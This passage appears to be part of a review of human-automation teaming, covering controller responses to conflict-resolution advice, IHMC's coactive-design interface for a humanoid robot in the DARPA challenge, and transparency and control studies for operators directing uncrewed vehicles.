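The optimised program differed between the two countries, with a target separation for this conflict of 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 miles in Sweden. Controllers prefer different margins, and they tended to respond better to optimised advice when its margin was close to their own. For the personal advice, the researchers had only six solutions from each controller for each conflict, too few to train a reliable model. They worked out the recommendations by looking for patterns themselves, although most controllers hadn't been very consistent in their solutions.

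Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. That conclusion is too strong, because the Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice for one of the two conflicts. A safer conclusion is that the margin mattered and that copying a person's past solutions was an unreliable way to get it right.

The researchers expected fuller explanations to make controllers more favourable to the advice. They found no overall effect, and the results leaned slightly the other way. They reasonably suggest that once a controller can see how much margin the computer is aiming for, she can tell whether she agrees with it. In the Italian version of the conflict in the table, controllers whose preferred margin was farther from the optimised advice agreed with it more than the others did when they saw only a line. With the full explanation, they agreed with it less than the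 others did, although this second difference could easily be due to chance.

This part of the evidence is suggestive at best. With seven measures, three levels of explanation and two conflicts in each country, there were 84 possible comparisons between controllers whose margins were close to the computer's and those whose margins weren't. Eleven were statistically significant, compared with about four expected by chance. But the reasoning is sound. If better observability works, people should refuse more of the advice that doesn't suit them, so designers may be wrong to judge an explanation by whether it increases acceptance.

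Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers tune some settings, most promisingly the separation margin, while the computer optimises everything else. Controllers could then shape the search as well as correct its results. Having each controller enter a preferred margin would also be easier than learning it from a handful of past conflicts.

Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) note that few of the many algorithms proposed for air traffic management have reached everyday use in resolving conflicts. They extend the solution space from single headings and speeds to whole paths, and aim for a real-time planner that controllers can interpret and that respects their working constraints.

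### Intervening early or late

In MUFASA and MAHALO, the computer showed the controller every conflict well before it had to be resolved. Under control by exception, which the FAA had adopted for airlines' route requests, the controller must first decide whether to intervene. In the proposed system that Dekker and Woods studied, that meant judging whether the crews could keep their aircraft apart without the controller's help.

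In one session, four controllers, a pilot and a dispatcher looked at a picture of a future radar screen. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after starting to climb. The group couldn't agree on where it would go. One controller expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport, and another thought it would continue to its destination and circle there.

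The controllers couldn't agree on what to do either. One wanted to take control of all the incoming aircraft at once, and another replied that this would be "a mad scramble". If they took control of only the nearest few, they wouldn't know what the aircraft behind them would do. A general warning would be little use, because nobody knew what to warn the crews about. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another said that the crews would have a better view of the aircraft on their own displays.

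According to Dekker and Woods, a controller has to decide when to intervene, how many aircraft to control, and how much authority to take back from each. These decisions depend on one another. A controller who acts early doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many of them. This may overload her, and the pilots and airlines will want to know why she did it. If she waits, she can tell which aircraft are affected, but she then has to give them detailed orders in very little time.

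The participants had no time limit, so haste can't explain why they failed to agree. For the same reason, the session is better evidence of the difficulty of acting early than of acting late. Six people discussing one incident can't show how common the problem would be, though Dekker and Woods found the same dependence between the decisions in other sessions, on turbulence, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

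The geometry of conflicts supports the same conclusion. Suppose the controller in the earlier example is wrong about the other aircraft's heading by 10 degrees. At 50 miles, her estimate of how far apart the two aircraft will pass is off by 4.4 miles, nearly the entire required separation. At 10 miles, it is off by only 0.9 miles. So while a turn of 11 degrees would be enough, she can't be sure the aircraft needs to turn at all. By the time she is fairly sure, it needs to turn 60 degrees.

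Experience may not help controllers much in judging when to intervene. Dekker and Woods argue that a close call makes controllers intervene earlier for a while. But intervening early removes the evidence of whether it was necessary, so controllers may gradually go back to waiting longer, until the next close call.

An alarm is as hard to time here as in Klein and colleagues' example of ice on a wing. It also divides the work so that the computer does everything before the alarm and the controller does everything after it. Dekker and Woods would prefer the computer to report continuously how much difficulty it is having with the situation, and to let the controller ask why. They also want the controller to have options short of taking over. In one session, controllers thought that telling all the aircraft which area to avoid, a constraint in the terms used earlier, would be easier than directing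 each one individually.

### What a refusal is worth at ten miles

In MUFASA, controllers took about seven seconds on average to refuse a recommendation. For the two aircraft in the earlier example, a seven-second delay at 50 miles increases the smallest safe turn by about a third of a degree. At 10 miles, it increases the turn from 60 degrees to almost 70 and leaves 21 seconds before the aircraft are too close. The controller has the same authority to refuse at either distance. At 50 miles she can use it to get a solution she prefers, but at 10 miles she may only be replacing the computer's emergency turn with a worse one of her own.

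The controller's authority is therefore most useful while the aircraft are still far apart, when she has the least reason to think she needs it. The Solution Space Diagram could help, because its coloured areas grow gradually as other aircraft approach and don't depend on an alarm. But it only appears when she clicks on an aircraft, so she must already suspect a problem. The diagram would have been less reliable for the aircraft that lost its radio, since nobody could assume it would hold its course.

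The choice of default, which made no difference in MUFASA, also starts to matter when time is short. If the computer needs the controller's approval, both aircraft carry on towards each other while she is still thinking, whereas if it acts unless she objects, the recommended turn goes ahead. A designer has to choose the default in advance, and the better choice depends on whether a late, unchecked turn is more dangerous than no turn.

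## A humanoid robot in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge

A robot standing at a table, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop while its operator thinks. The operator may therefore have time to inspect each movement before the robot makes it and correct any that look wrong. In 2013, a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) won the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge with software that relied on such corrections. The team had earlier tried to automate part of one task completely, but this kept failing. It then let the operator see the robot's next action, and later let the operator change it.

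### The contest

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the Virtual Robotics Challenge in June 2013. This was the first phase of a competition to develop robots for disasters like the one at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified. They all controlled the same simulated humanoid robot, Atlas, which had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. There were three tasks:

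- Driving: climb into a vehicle, drive along a road with obstacles and get out again.
- Walking: cross mud, hills and debris.
- Hose: pick up a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve.

Each team attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes and up to four points for each attempt. DARPA varied details such as where the objects were and how much the valve resisted turning, and didn't reveal them beforehand.

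The operators knew only what the robot's sensors sent back, and DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second. DARPA also rewarded teams for sending less data, to encourage more autonomous robots. Under the strictest limit, 64 bits per second, IHMC's operators could send about one position command a second. The team decided that close cooperation between the robot and the operator was worth a penalty for using more data. The penalty was small. On DARPA's measure of data saved, IHMC scored 95 and the runner-up 99.

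### Who can do each step, and who can help

IHMC used a method called coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues developed and some of them applied in the contest. Designers often divide a task into parts and assign each part to either the robot or the person. In coactive design, they ask who could do each part and who could help, and enter the answers in an interdependence analysis table. They fill it in as follows:

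1. They break the task into steps and list what each step requires, such as recognising an object or lifting a weight.
2. They list the possible arrangements. In the contest there were two: the robot performs the step with the operator's support, or the operator performs it with the robot's support.
3. They give each partner a colour for each requirement, using the scheme below.
4. They choose which arrangements to support, and work out what each partner must then be able to see, predict and direct.

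| Colour | Meaning for the performer | Meaning for the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability, but not enough | Must help, or the step will fail |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

A robot that recognises a coffee mug most of the time is rated yellow as a performer, and a person who can identify the mugs it misses is rated yellow as a supporter. A system can work without this kind of optional help, but Johnson and colleagues think that how well a team handles it often separates great teams from good ones.

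Four of the steps in picking up the hose led to quite different designs:

| Step | Robot | Operator | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the steps to the table | Can do it | Can't help with balance because of the delay | Make the robot's walking reliable |
| Recognise the hose | Can't do it | Can do it easily | Let the operator tell the robot where the hose is |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not every time | Can do it, but not every time | Let either of them do it and each help the other |
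| Check the grasp | Can't do it | Can do it with a good enough view | Let the operator see around the hand |

The table's entries depend partly on what the designers have built so far, so the team had to keep revising the table during development. For example, the operator could recognise the hose only because an early version of the software already sent her video.

The requirements for seeing, predicting and directing follow from the choices in the last column. To recognise the hose, the operator must see the camera image, and she needs a way to give the robot the hose's position. To help position the hand, she must be able to see it, predict where the arm will go next and change that movement. To check the grasp, she needs a view of the hand and the hose, and the robot must wait for her judgement before it lifts.

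Even when the robot was walking, the operator could choose where it put its feet. IHMC's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017) explains that the operator did all the planning for the walking task and the robot did all the balancing. A robot that is losing its balance can't wait half a second for advice. The software coloured each planned footstep by risk, based on the slope of the foot and the distance from the previous step. An operator who saw a risky step could move it or choose another path before the robot set off.

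The table also helped the team decide what not to build. The teams had only nine months to prepare, so IHMC left out a program to recognise the hose, which would have taken time to write and still been less reliable than a person looking at a picture.

### A virtual hose and a virtual arm

The operator's screen had two views of a three-dimensional model of the robot's surroundings. One was from the robot's own position, with live video, and the other let the operator see the scene from any angle. In the hose task, the operator needed the second view to check the grasp, because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera. The operator changed the angle an average of 34 times per run and issued 87% of the commands from this view.

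The operator showed the robot where the hose was by placing a virtual hose in the model and dragging it until it lined up with the sensor data. The robot could then use the virtual hose's position to plan where to stand and how to grasp. The virtual hose would drift away from the sensor data because the robot's estimate of its own position was slightly wrong. The drift made the error visible, and the operator corrected it by dragging the virtual hose back into place. The operators made 34 such adjustments after first placing the virtual hose. Johnson and colleagues believe that leaving these errors uncorrected could easily have caused a failure.

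The virtual arm dealt with a harder problem, because each of the robot's arms had six joints and people find it difficult to work out which positions such an arm can reach. To put the hand in a given place at a given angle, software has to find joint angles that will get it there, a calculation known as inverse kinematics, and for some positions there is no solution.

The operator dragged the virtual hand to where she wanted the real one, and the software drew the arm in that position. The drawn arm was green if the real one could reach and red if it couldn't. The robot didn't move until she gave the command. John Carff, the team's main operator in a later phase, said in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that he could preview the arm's path and decide, "Yes, that's not going to collide with anything, so go for it."

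Like a plan lock, the virtual arm was both a display and a control. The operator moved it to explore what the robot could do, and could then order the movement she had just examined. The Solution Space Diagram similarly shows controllers their options, but it displays all the safe headings at once, while the operator tested one arm position at a time.

The operators used the virtual arm for 99% of their arm commands in the hose task. For the other 1%, they adjusted individual joints, which was much more laborious. Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without these joint commands.

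This control was nearly useless most of the time because the virtual arm was quicker and easier, so a designer who looked only at how often people used each control might have removed it. But when the virtual arm didn't offer what the operator needed, she had to have another way to move the real arm, and a better view of the virtual one wouldn't have helped.

### Three versions of a script

The team first tried to automate the hose task with a script. They recorded the commands from a successful attempt at grasping and lifting the hose, then had the robot play them back.

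Automatic playback of the movements failed many times. According to the interdependence table, the robot couldn't check its own grasp, and its hand didn't always end up in the right place. An operator issuing the commands herself could have noticed that the hand had missed the hose and tried again. Automatic playback removed this check, which was the only reliable one, so the robot went on to the next movement whether or not it was holding anything.

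In the second version, the robot played the script one step at a time, and the screen showed each movement before it happened, so the operator could check the grasp before the lift. But if something was wrong, she could only abort the script, and the team would have to record a new one. Like the circuit designer in Woods's example, she couldn't easily make a small correction.

The third version let the operator change, repeat or skip a step. IHMC's software displayed each scripted command as if she had just created it, so she could correct it with the same tools she used to control the robot directly. The software also stored the movements relative to the hose instead of the room, so if the hose was in a different place, she could move the virtual hose and the scripted movements would move with it.

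In the contest, the operators used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. The operators averaged nine pauses per run to check what had happened, and seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed to do what they were meant to. The operators recovered from all eight failures by trying again, making adjustments or using another method.

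Those recoveries were important because each run depended on so many scripts. If each script had an independent 16% chance of failing, and any failure ended the run, the chance of getting through ten scripts would be about 17% (0.84^10). The real failures may not have been independent, but a team that couldn't recover from them would probably have lost many more points than IHMC, which scored 19 of the 20 available for the hose task.

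It's harder to say how often the corrections were necessary. A careful operator might pause or adjust a movement that would have worked anyway, and nobody reran the scripts without the corrections.

The three versions come closer to separating observability from directability than NASA's study of the airport recommender, which added both at once. The separation is incomplete because the second version let the operator see the next movement and also stop before it, which is the weakest of the five powers a person can have over a machine's solution. The comparison is therefore between seeing the movement with the power to veto it and seeing it with the power to correct it.

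The evidence for the comparison is also informal. Johnson and colleagues mention "many frustrating failures" with the first version and judge the second insufficient, but they don't give success rates for either. There was no control group, and the developers were improving the rest of the software and getting more practice at the same time. Still, their explanation is convincing, because showing a person a badly placed hand helps only if someone can move it, and each version failed as one would expect from the table.

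The hose task suited this approach because the hose stayed in place. A pause took a few seconds of a 30-minute run, and the operator could use that time to look at the grasp from another angle.

### Why IHMC won

IHMC won the contest with 52 of 60 points. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) third with 34. IHMC had several advantages besides coactive design, so coactive design alone may not explain the 13-point lead.

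IHMC scored all 20 points for walking, 19 for the hose and only 13 for driving. Its researchers had specialised in walking robots for years and already had software for simulating them, so they worked on walking first. Its operators' ability to choose footsteps must have helped, but so did the robot's good balance.

The team also trained its operators thoroughly. Anyone on the team could try out for the role, but they had to score full marks on a task consistently, and do so again whenever the software changed. They practised on extra courses with steeper hills, thicker mud and the hose equipment rearranged. Each of the three events had its own operator and a co-pilot. The team put similar effort into testing its software automatically and making its commands use very little data.

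Like IHMC, MIT's team designed for cooperation between operators and robots. In the next phase of the competition, MIT's operators also fitted virtual objects to the sensor data and used them to guide a program that planned the robot's movements.

The number of falls offers some support for Johnson and colleagues' view that IHMC won by recovering from problems. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, but the team scored a third more points. In one driving run, the car left the road on a sharp turn and had to back up to avoid a building. The automatic method of selecting reverse failed because a jolt had moved the robot out of position. The operator could see what was wrong and put the car in reverse another way.

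But some recoveries relied on scripts the team had prepared for getting up, and the reports don't agree on how well the scripts worked. IHMC's tabulated results show that in one hose run the robot fell and ended up under the table, then got up and finished. Elsewhere, the same report says the robot got stuck under the table and ran out of time.

Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same tools without coactive design, but argue that the method offers a repeatable procedure and a way to judge the results. The contest can't test this claim because it compared whole teams, and no second team built an interface for the same robot with the same skills but without the table.

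### Moving to a real robot

The next phase, the Trials, took place in Miami in December 2013 with physical robots and eight tasks, including opening doors, closing valves and cutting through a wall. IHMC came second. Johnson (2015) reports that it competed against 16 other teams and credits the result to reliable hardware and good software practices as well as design for human-robot teamwork.

The virtual tools were less reliable on the real Atlas. In the simulation, the operator's screen showed the robot accurately, but the real robot's sensors reported slightly wrong joint angles, so the arm on the screen wasn't quite where the actual arm was. An operator could have lined up the virtual hand perfectly and still missed. To estimate the errors, the team fixed a visual target to each arm and took images of it as it moved around in front of the camera. The laser also produced false points around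 the edges of objects, which made the objects' thickness hard to judge. The team coloured the points by depth to help operators estimate the thickness themselves.

Some mistakes had little to do with the quality of the display or the controls. The team knew the robot had a weak right knee and had to stand up straight after turning a valve and before walking. They forgot this during the valve task, and the robot fell when its knee collapsed.

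At the Finals in California in 2015, teams had an hour to complete all eight tasks in sequence. On the first day, IHMC's robot fell while stepping down from a high concrete block. It should have leaned forward and stood taller, and the operators had settings for this but didn't realise the step required them. It fell again on the stairs, partly because of a programming error. The next day it completed every task in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, which earned second place and a million dollars. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*.

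By then, running this one robot took four people in the control room. Carff gave it all its commands, a co-pilot read out reminders from a checklist of mistakes made in practice, and two others planned the order of the work. IHMC collected data on the co-pilot's role and concluded that this arrangement could prevent many failures. The checklist helped Carff remember when to use the controls he had, but it didn't give him more authority over the robot or a better view of it.

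After the contest, IHMC tried to have the robot do more on its own while still letting the operator correct it. In one demonstration, Atlas found balls on the floor, walked to them and picked them up on its own. If the operator saw that the robot had planned a bad footstep, she could pause the robot, move the footstep and let the robot continue from where it had stopped. If it was searching a cluttered room for something she could already see, she could tell it where to look.

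This avoids the main fault of the second script, where any error meant starting again. IHMC says this approach made operators more confident and the work faster and more reliable, but doesn't report by how much. The tests took place in a laboratory with good lighting, flat floors and an uninterrupted network connection. IHMC concluded that humanoid robots still weren't ready for real disasters because they lacked balance, autonomy and the ability to recognise and respond to problems.

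## One operator directing many uncrewed vehicles

IHMC needed four people to run one robot at the DARPA Finals. Armed forces instead want one person to direct several aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Nobody can steer that many vehicles individually, so the operator has to direct a computer planner that assigns tasks and works out routes. She can choose between finished plans, change what the planner optimises, or call a "play", a named template with adjustable details.

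### Why the operator needs a planner

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification* (Chan, 2017) cites an estimate that one person can manage about four or five uncrewed vehicles, and only with a lot of automation, such as autopilots. One limit is the operator's attention. If each vehicle needs 20 seconds of attention every minute, three vehicles take up all the operator's time and a fourth has to wait.

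Another limit is the number of possible plans. There are more than a million ways to share ten tasks among four vehicles (4^10), even before choosing the order of the tasks. A computer can search these plans much faster than a person can. But Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planners are brittle. A planner usually considers only the factors its designers chose to measure, with weights they fixed in advance. If the commander's priorities change during a mission, the planner keeps optimising for the old ones.

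Clare and colleagues used a test system called OPS-USERS, in which one operator supervises two drones, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles search for and track targets, and divide the work by auction. Each vehicle's software calculates how much a task would improve the score of its own plan and bids that amount. The vehicles exchange bids, the highest bidder gets the task, and the process repeats until there are no conflicts. If searching a harbour would add 8 points to the boat's plan and 5 to a drone's, the boat searches the harbour. The vehicles can carry out their plans even when they lose contact with the operator.

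The operator can't give orders to a particular vehicle. She can create a task, such as searching one part of the map, but the auction determines which vehicle does it. Only she can identify targets and approve weapon launches. When the planner finds a plan that it scores at least 5% higher than the current one, a button flashes. She can then accept the plan, reject it, or drag leftover tasks into it to see whether the planner can fit them in.

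### Picking between two plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested how much a planning agent should explain. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles through 24 missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the agent's calculations left out something, such as the commander's intentions or a new intelligence report, that participants had received in messages.

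They completed eight missions with each of three displays:

- The basic display showed only the plan, such as which boat would search which sector.
- A fuller display added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in text and in a chart.
- The fullest display also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The table uses rates from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency. The first two figures for the basic display are calculated by subtracting the gains given in the review. The last column combines the two rates, weighted for five correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

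| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Accepting Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of the missions. Participants did only slightly better than that with the basic display but much better with the fullest one, with no increase in workload or response time.

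Showing operators the agent's uncertainty barely affected correct acceptances but raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points. This makes sense, because an operator who knows what the agent is unsure about can check whether her own information resolves it.

Participants had the same authority throughout the experiment. They could reject Plan A only by choosing Plan B, which is better than having only a veto because an alternative was always ready. But they couldn't combine the boat from one plan with the drone from the other, so the experiment doesn't show how well the explanations would have helped them repair a plan.

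*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used the same three levels of explanation in a quite similar task, where participants defended a base. Fuller explanations again improved decisions without a significant increase in workload, but this time people took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read.

More information can also make decisions worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, than when it gave none. This benefit disappeared when the agent also gave the time of the report. Wright and colleagues thought the extra detail had created ambiguity. For example, fog from an hour ago might have lifted, and participants may not have known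 whether the agent had allowed for that.

*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which discusses two more studies of vehicle teams, warns that showing uncertainty may lower people's trust in an agent and make it seem less usable. But Mercado and colleagues found that people trusted the agent's recommendations most with the fullest display. Lower trust would be reasonable if an agent was wrong three times out of eight. If designers hide the uncertainty to make an agent more popular, people may find it harder to reject its mistakes.

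### When explanations make people agree

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments that used a simpler task and got a less encouraging result. Participants had to choose which of two vehicles to send on a mission by weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and adjusting for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested one. In the two most recent experiments, its advice was correct 80% of the time.

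The fuller display showed participants how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores. Across the six experiments, this led to more correct acceptances, faster correct decisions and lower workload, but not to more correct rejections. It also made participants more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

Tatasciore and colleagues' results may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because the two systems made different kinds of mistakes. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong because it lacked information that the participants had. Tatasciore and colleagues' Recommender was wrong because it had overlooked a condition on the map or miscalculated its effect. To find these mistakes, participants had to compare the fuller display's bar charts with the map, and in the last experiment they had at most 30 seconds. People who don't make that comparison may find a neat chart persuasive.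 The Recommender was also wrong less often than Mercado and colleagues' agent, which gave participants less reason to check.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people would use an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants could choose the fuller display for each mission. They chose it about 41% of the time, and more often when the mission seemed difficult. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 never chose it and 12 always did. Participants' decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than with either fixed display. They could control what they saw, but couldn't change how the Recommender weighed the factors.

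*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with a similar task, found that displaying the program's reasoning helped people decide, but a shorter message stating whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident didn't. This fits the fog example, since an operator can learn what to check from a note about fog but not from a general confidence rating. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency made people's decisions more accurate, but feedback intended to correct their trust in the automation didn't.

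Reviews of the wider research don't settle whether transparency generally helps. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi and colleagues combined ten studies statistically and couldn't conclude that it improves performance on average. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 studies, found that workload sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Results for response time were also mixed. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who weren't experts in the task, mostly students or local residents.

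There may be no useful average effect of transparency, because the term covers such different information. A warning about fog and a timestamp on an old report both count as "more transparency", but one can help an operator reject a bad plan while the other confuses her. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that explanations often help novices recognise good advice, and that they also help when the advice is bad if they point to something the person can check.

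### Changing what the planner optimises

An operator who can only choose between plans depends on the planner to produce a good one. In an experiment published in 2012, Clare and colleagues let operators of OPS-USERS change the planner's priorities during a mission. The five priorities were covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

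Thirty people each used one of three versions of the planner. With the fixed version, they couldn't change the priorities. With the single-choice version, they could select one priority at a time. With the checkbox version, they could select any combination, and the selected priorities counted equally. Clare and colleagues used on-off choices instead of sliders because people who adjust a number often stay too close to its starting value.

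When the operator selected a priority, it got a weight of 1. An unselected priority normally kept a weight of 0.05, so it could still influence the choice between otherwise similar plans. But destroying hostile targets got a weight of 0 unless the operator selected it, because even a small positive weight might have led the planner to schedule an attack just because the attack slightly improved the score.

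Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. In one, the orders stayed the same. In the other, they changed every five minutes:

| Minutes | Orders |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much ground as possible. Tracking is a low priority. Don't destroy anything. |
| 5–10 | Search the southeast and southwest, then track known targets. Don't destroy anything. |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets. |
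| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets. |

The orders for minutes 10 to 15 ranked three priorities, and operators could not fully enter that ranking in either adjustable version. Operators with the single-choice version had to ignore two of the priorities, and those with checkboxes had to treat all three as equal or leave some out. Finer weights would have helped, although some balanced plans might never come first under any weights, as with NASA's airport recommender.

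The three groups did about equally well at searching, finding and tracking targets, and destroying hostile ones, though with only thirty people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The groups differed more clearly in how well operators understood what was going on. During the missions, operators received reports revealing whether unidentified targets were friendly or hostile, and had to relabel them on the map. Both groups with adjustable priorities did this more accurately than the group without them. Operators with checkboxes also answered questions about the mission more accurately than either of the other groups, though one of the two differences was just short of statistical significance.

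Operators with checkboxes also rated their own performance and confidence highest, and had more spare mental capacity. They changed the priorities less often than those with the single-choice version, probably because they didn't have to keep switching between two priorities they wanted at once. This suggests that a more flexible control can be less work to use than a simpler one that keeps forcing people to compromise.

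However, people don't always give the highest ratings to the software that produces the best results. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, in which six people planned missions in advance. In some versions of the software, they could change the weights given to targets, risk, missile use, distance and time. The instructions encouraged them to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time. The best plans on those two measures came from a version that didn't let people change the weights. Yet people gave their highest rating to the version that offered the most control, and trusted its solutions more.

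The participants explained afterwards that they had set their own limits on risk. If a commander would have agreed with those limits, their plans were better than their scores. If the commander cared only about targets and time, the participants had used their control to replace the commander's goals with their own. Measuring performance therefore requires deciding whose goals count, and an operator who controls the weights makes part of that decision.

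*Mixed-Initiative Strategies for Real-time Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) also reports outdoor flights with real vehicles, which let the researchers study failures and environmental uncertainty. In the simulated experiment, the sensors never missed a target or raised a false alarm. An operator whose vehicles sometimes break down might need to change the priorities more often and would have less time to do it.

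### Calling a play

A manager usually directs people by telling them what she wants done, in as much detail as seems necessary, rather than by setting weights. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argue that supervising a machine should be more like this kind of delegation. This is rarely possible because designers have usually fixed in advance what the person and the machine each do.

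In the Playbook system that Miller and colleagues developed, the operator directs vehicles by calling plays, much as a sports coach would. For example, the operator might select a play called "search an area" and mark a harbour on the map, and the software would choose the vehicles and their routes. If she had more time or knew something the software didn't, she could also specify that a boat should go first or that every vehicle must keep away from a ferry. NASA's airport recommender uses the same idea for diversions and has 13 emergency plays.

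Plays therefore combine several of the powers described earlier. The operator selects from a list when she chooses a play, and sets a constraint when she keeps vehicles away from the ferry. Naming the boat gives her more control, because she substitutes part of the solution herself, which OPS-USERS didn't allow.

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple version of Playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the experiment, they could call plays, steer robots by setting points to travel through, or both.

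In one experiment, where the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, the delegation interface helped people win more often and finish faster. In another, people did best when they could use both plays and manual control, though their workload rose slightly. This result partly answers Clare and colleagues' criticism that predetermined plays may be too limiting for complex and uncertain missions, because an operator with manual control can still act when no play fits. IHMC's operators did something similar when they controlled the robot's joints individually because the virtual arm couldn't do what they needed.

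The remaining experiment compared eight interfaces. Some let people give both general and detailed orders, to one robot or several, while others restricted these choices. People performed better with the flexible interfaces when directing four robots, but not when directing eight. The likely reason is that people with eight robots had no time to spare for choosing how to give an order. If so, an operator loses the benefit of flexible control at about the point where she has too many vehicles to steer individually.

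### Testing explanation and control separately

The experiments on explanations varied what people could see but not how much control they had, and the RoboFlag experiments compared ways of giving orders. Neither set of experiments shows whether an explanation is more useful to someone who can change the plan.

Clare and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but like NASA's study of the airport recommender, it changed directability and observability at once. The panel of checkboxes let operators set the planner's priorities and also reminded them what those priorities were, so either function could explain the improvement in awareness.

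The review of 17 transparency studies found no experiment based on Johnson and colleagues' model of observability, predictability and directability. All 17 compared smaller and larger amounts of information. An experiment that separated the effects of observability and directability would need four groups: one given an explanation of the plan, one given adjustable priorities, one given both and one given neither.

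Such an experiment could reveal an effect that studies of explanations alone would miss. For example, an operator might know that the fog is thick and learn that the planner cannot reliably predict how fog will affect its drones. This warning is of little use if she can only choose between two plans that both rely on the drones, but it could save the mission if she can tell the planner to use the boat instead.

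### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot directing drones has the same problem as other operators, but must also fly an aircraft. Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024), in *Exploring human‑autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, consider how an F-35 pilot might work with "loyal wingmen", drones that fly ahead to find or attack enemy air defences. In the system they describe, the operator can choose whether the drones search an area randomly or cover all of it evenly, without having to plan individual routes.

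Stensrud and colleagues argue that the best way to share control depends on how complex the fight is (such as the number of radars, missile launchers and command posts) and how quickly it changes (for example, when enemy fighters arrive). If there are few threats and they stay put, the pilot can settle in advance what the drones do for themselves, which requires little communication during the flight. If there are many threats and they keep changing, no one can divide up the work neatly beforehand, so the pilot and the drones need to adjust to each other as they go. For this, Stensrud and colleagues favour coactive design, the method IHMC used for its robot.

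But they also warn that this kind of mutual adjustment may be too slow for urgent tasks, at least initially. This is a serious difficulty because a rapidly changing fight is also likely to leave a pilot very little time. IHMC's operator could pause the robot and look at its hand from another angle, but a pilot can't pause a drone that is approaching a missile launcher. Stensrud and colleagues suggest combining a planned division of work with adjustments during the mission. This seems sensible, but their paper is conceptual, and they leave testing to future experiments and simulations.

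A designer could apply this suggestion by having the pilot set most of the limits before take-off, such as areas to avoid and targets that always need approval. She would then have fewer decisions to make in flight, and would know what the drones would do if she made none.

### Orders in plain language

Plays and checkboxes work only if the designers have anticipated what the operator will want. Large language models can partly remove this limitation by turning orders in ordinary words into vehicle commands. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), developers usually give the model a description of the commands that a drone accepts. The model can then convert "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into a series of points for the drone to fly through, without special training for that task.

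Some systems also apply constraints. AeroAgent, which the review describes, splits a mission into basic flight actions while respecting altitude limits and no-fly zones. TypeFly restricts the model to a very small programming language with commands such as "take off", "move" and "rotate". The model can write these short programs in under half a second, about ten times faster than it writes ordinary code, so it can replan during a flight.

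*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that uses a model to turn a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for a group of drones. In tests with three models, the drones located the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (95.7%).

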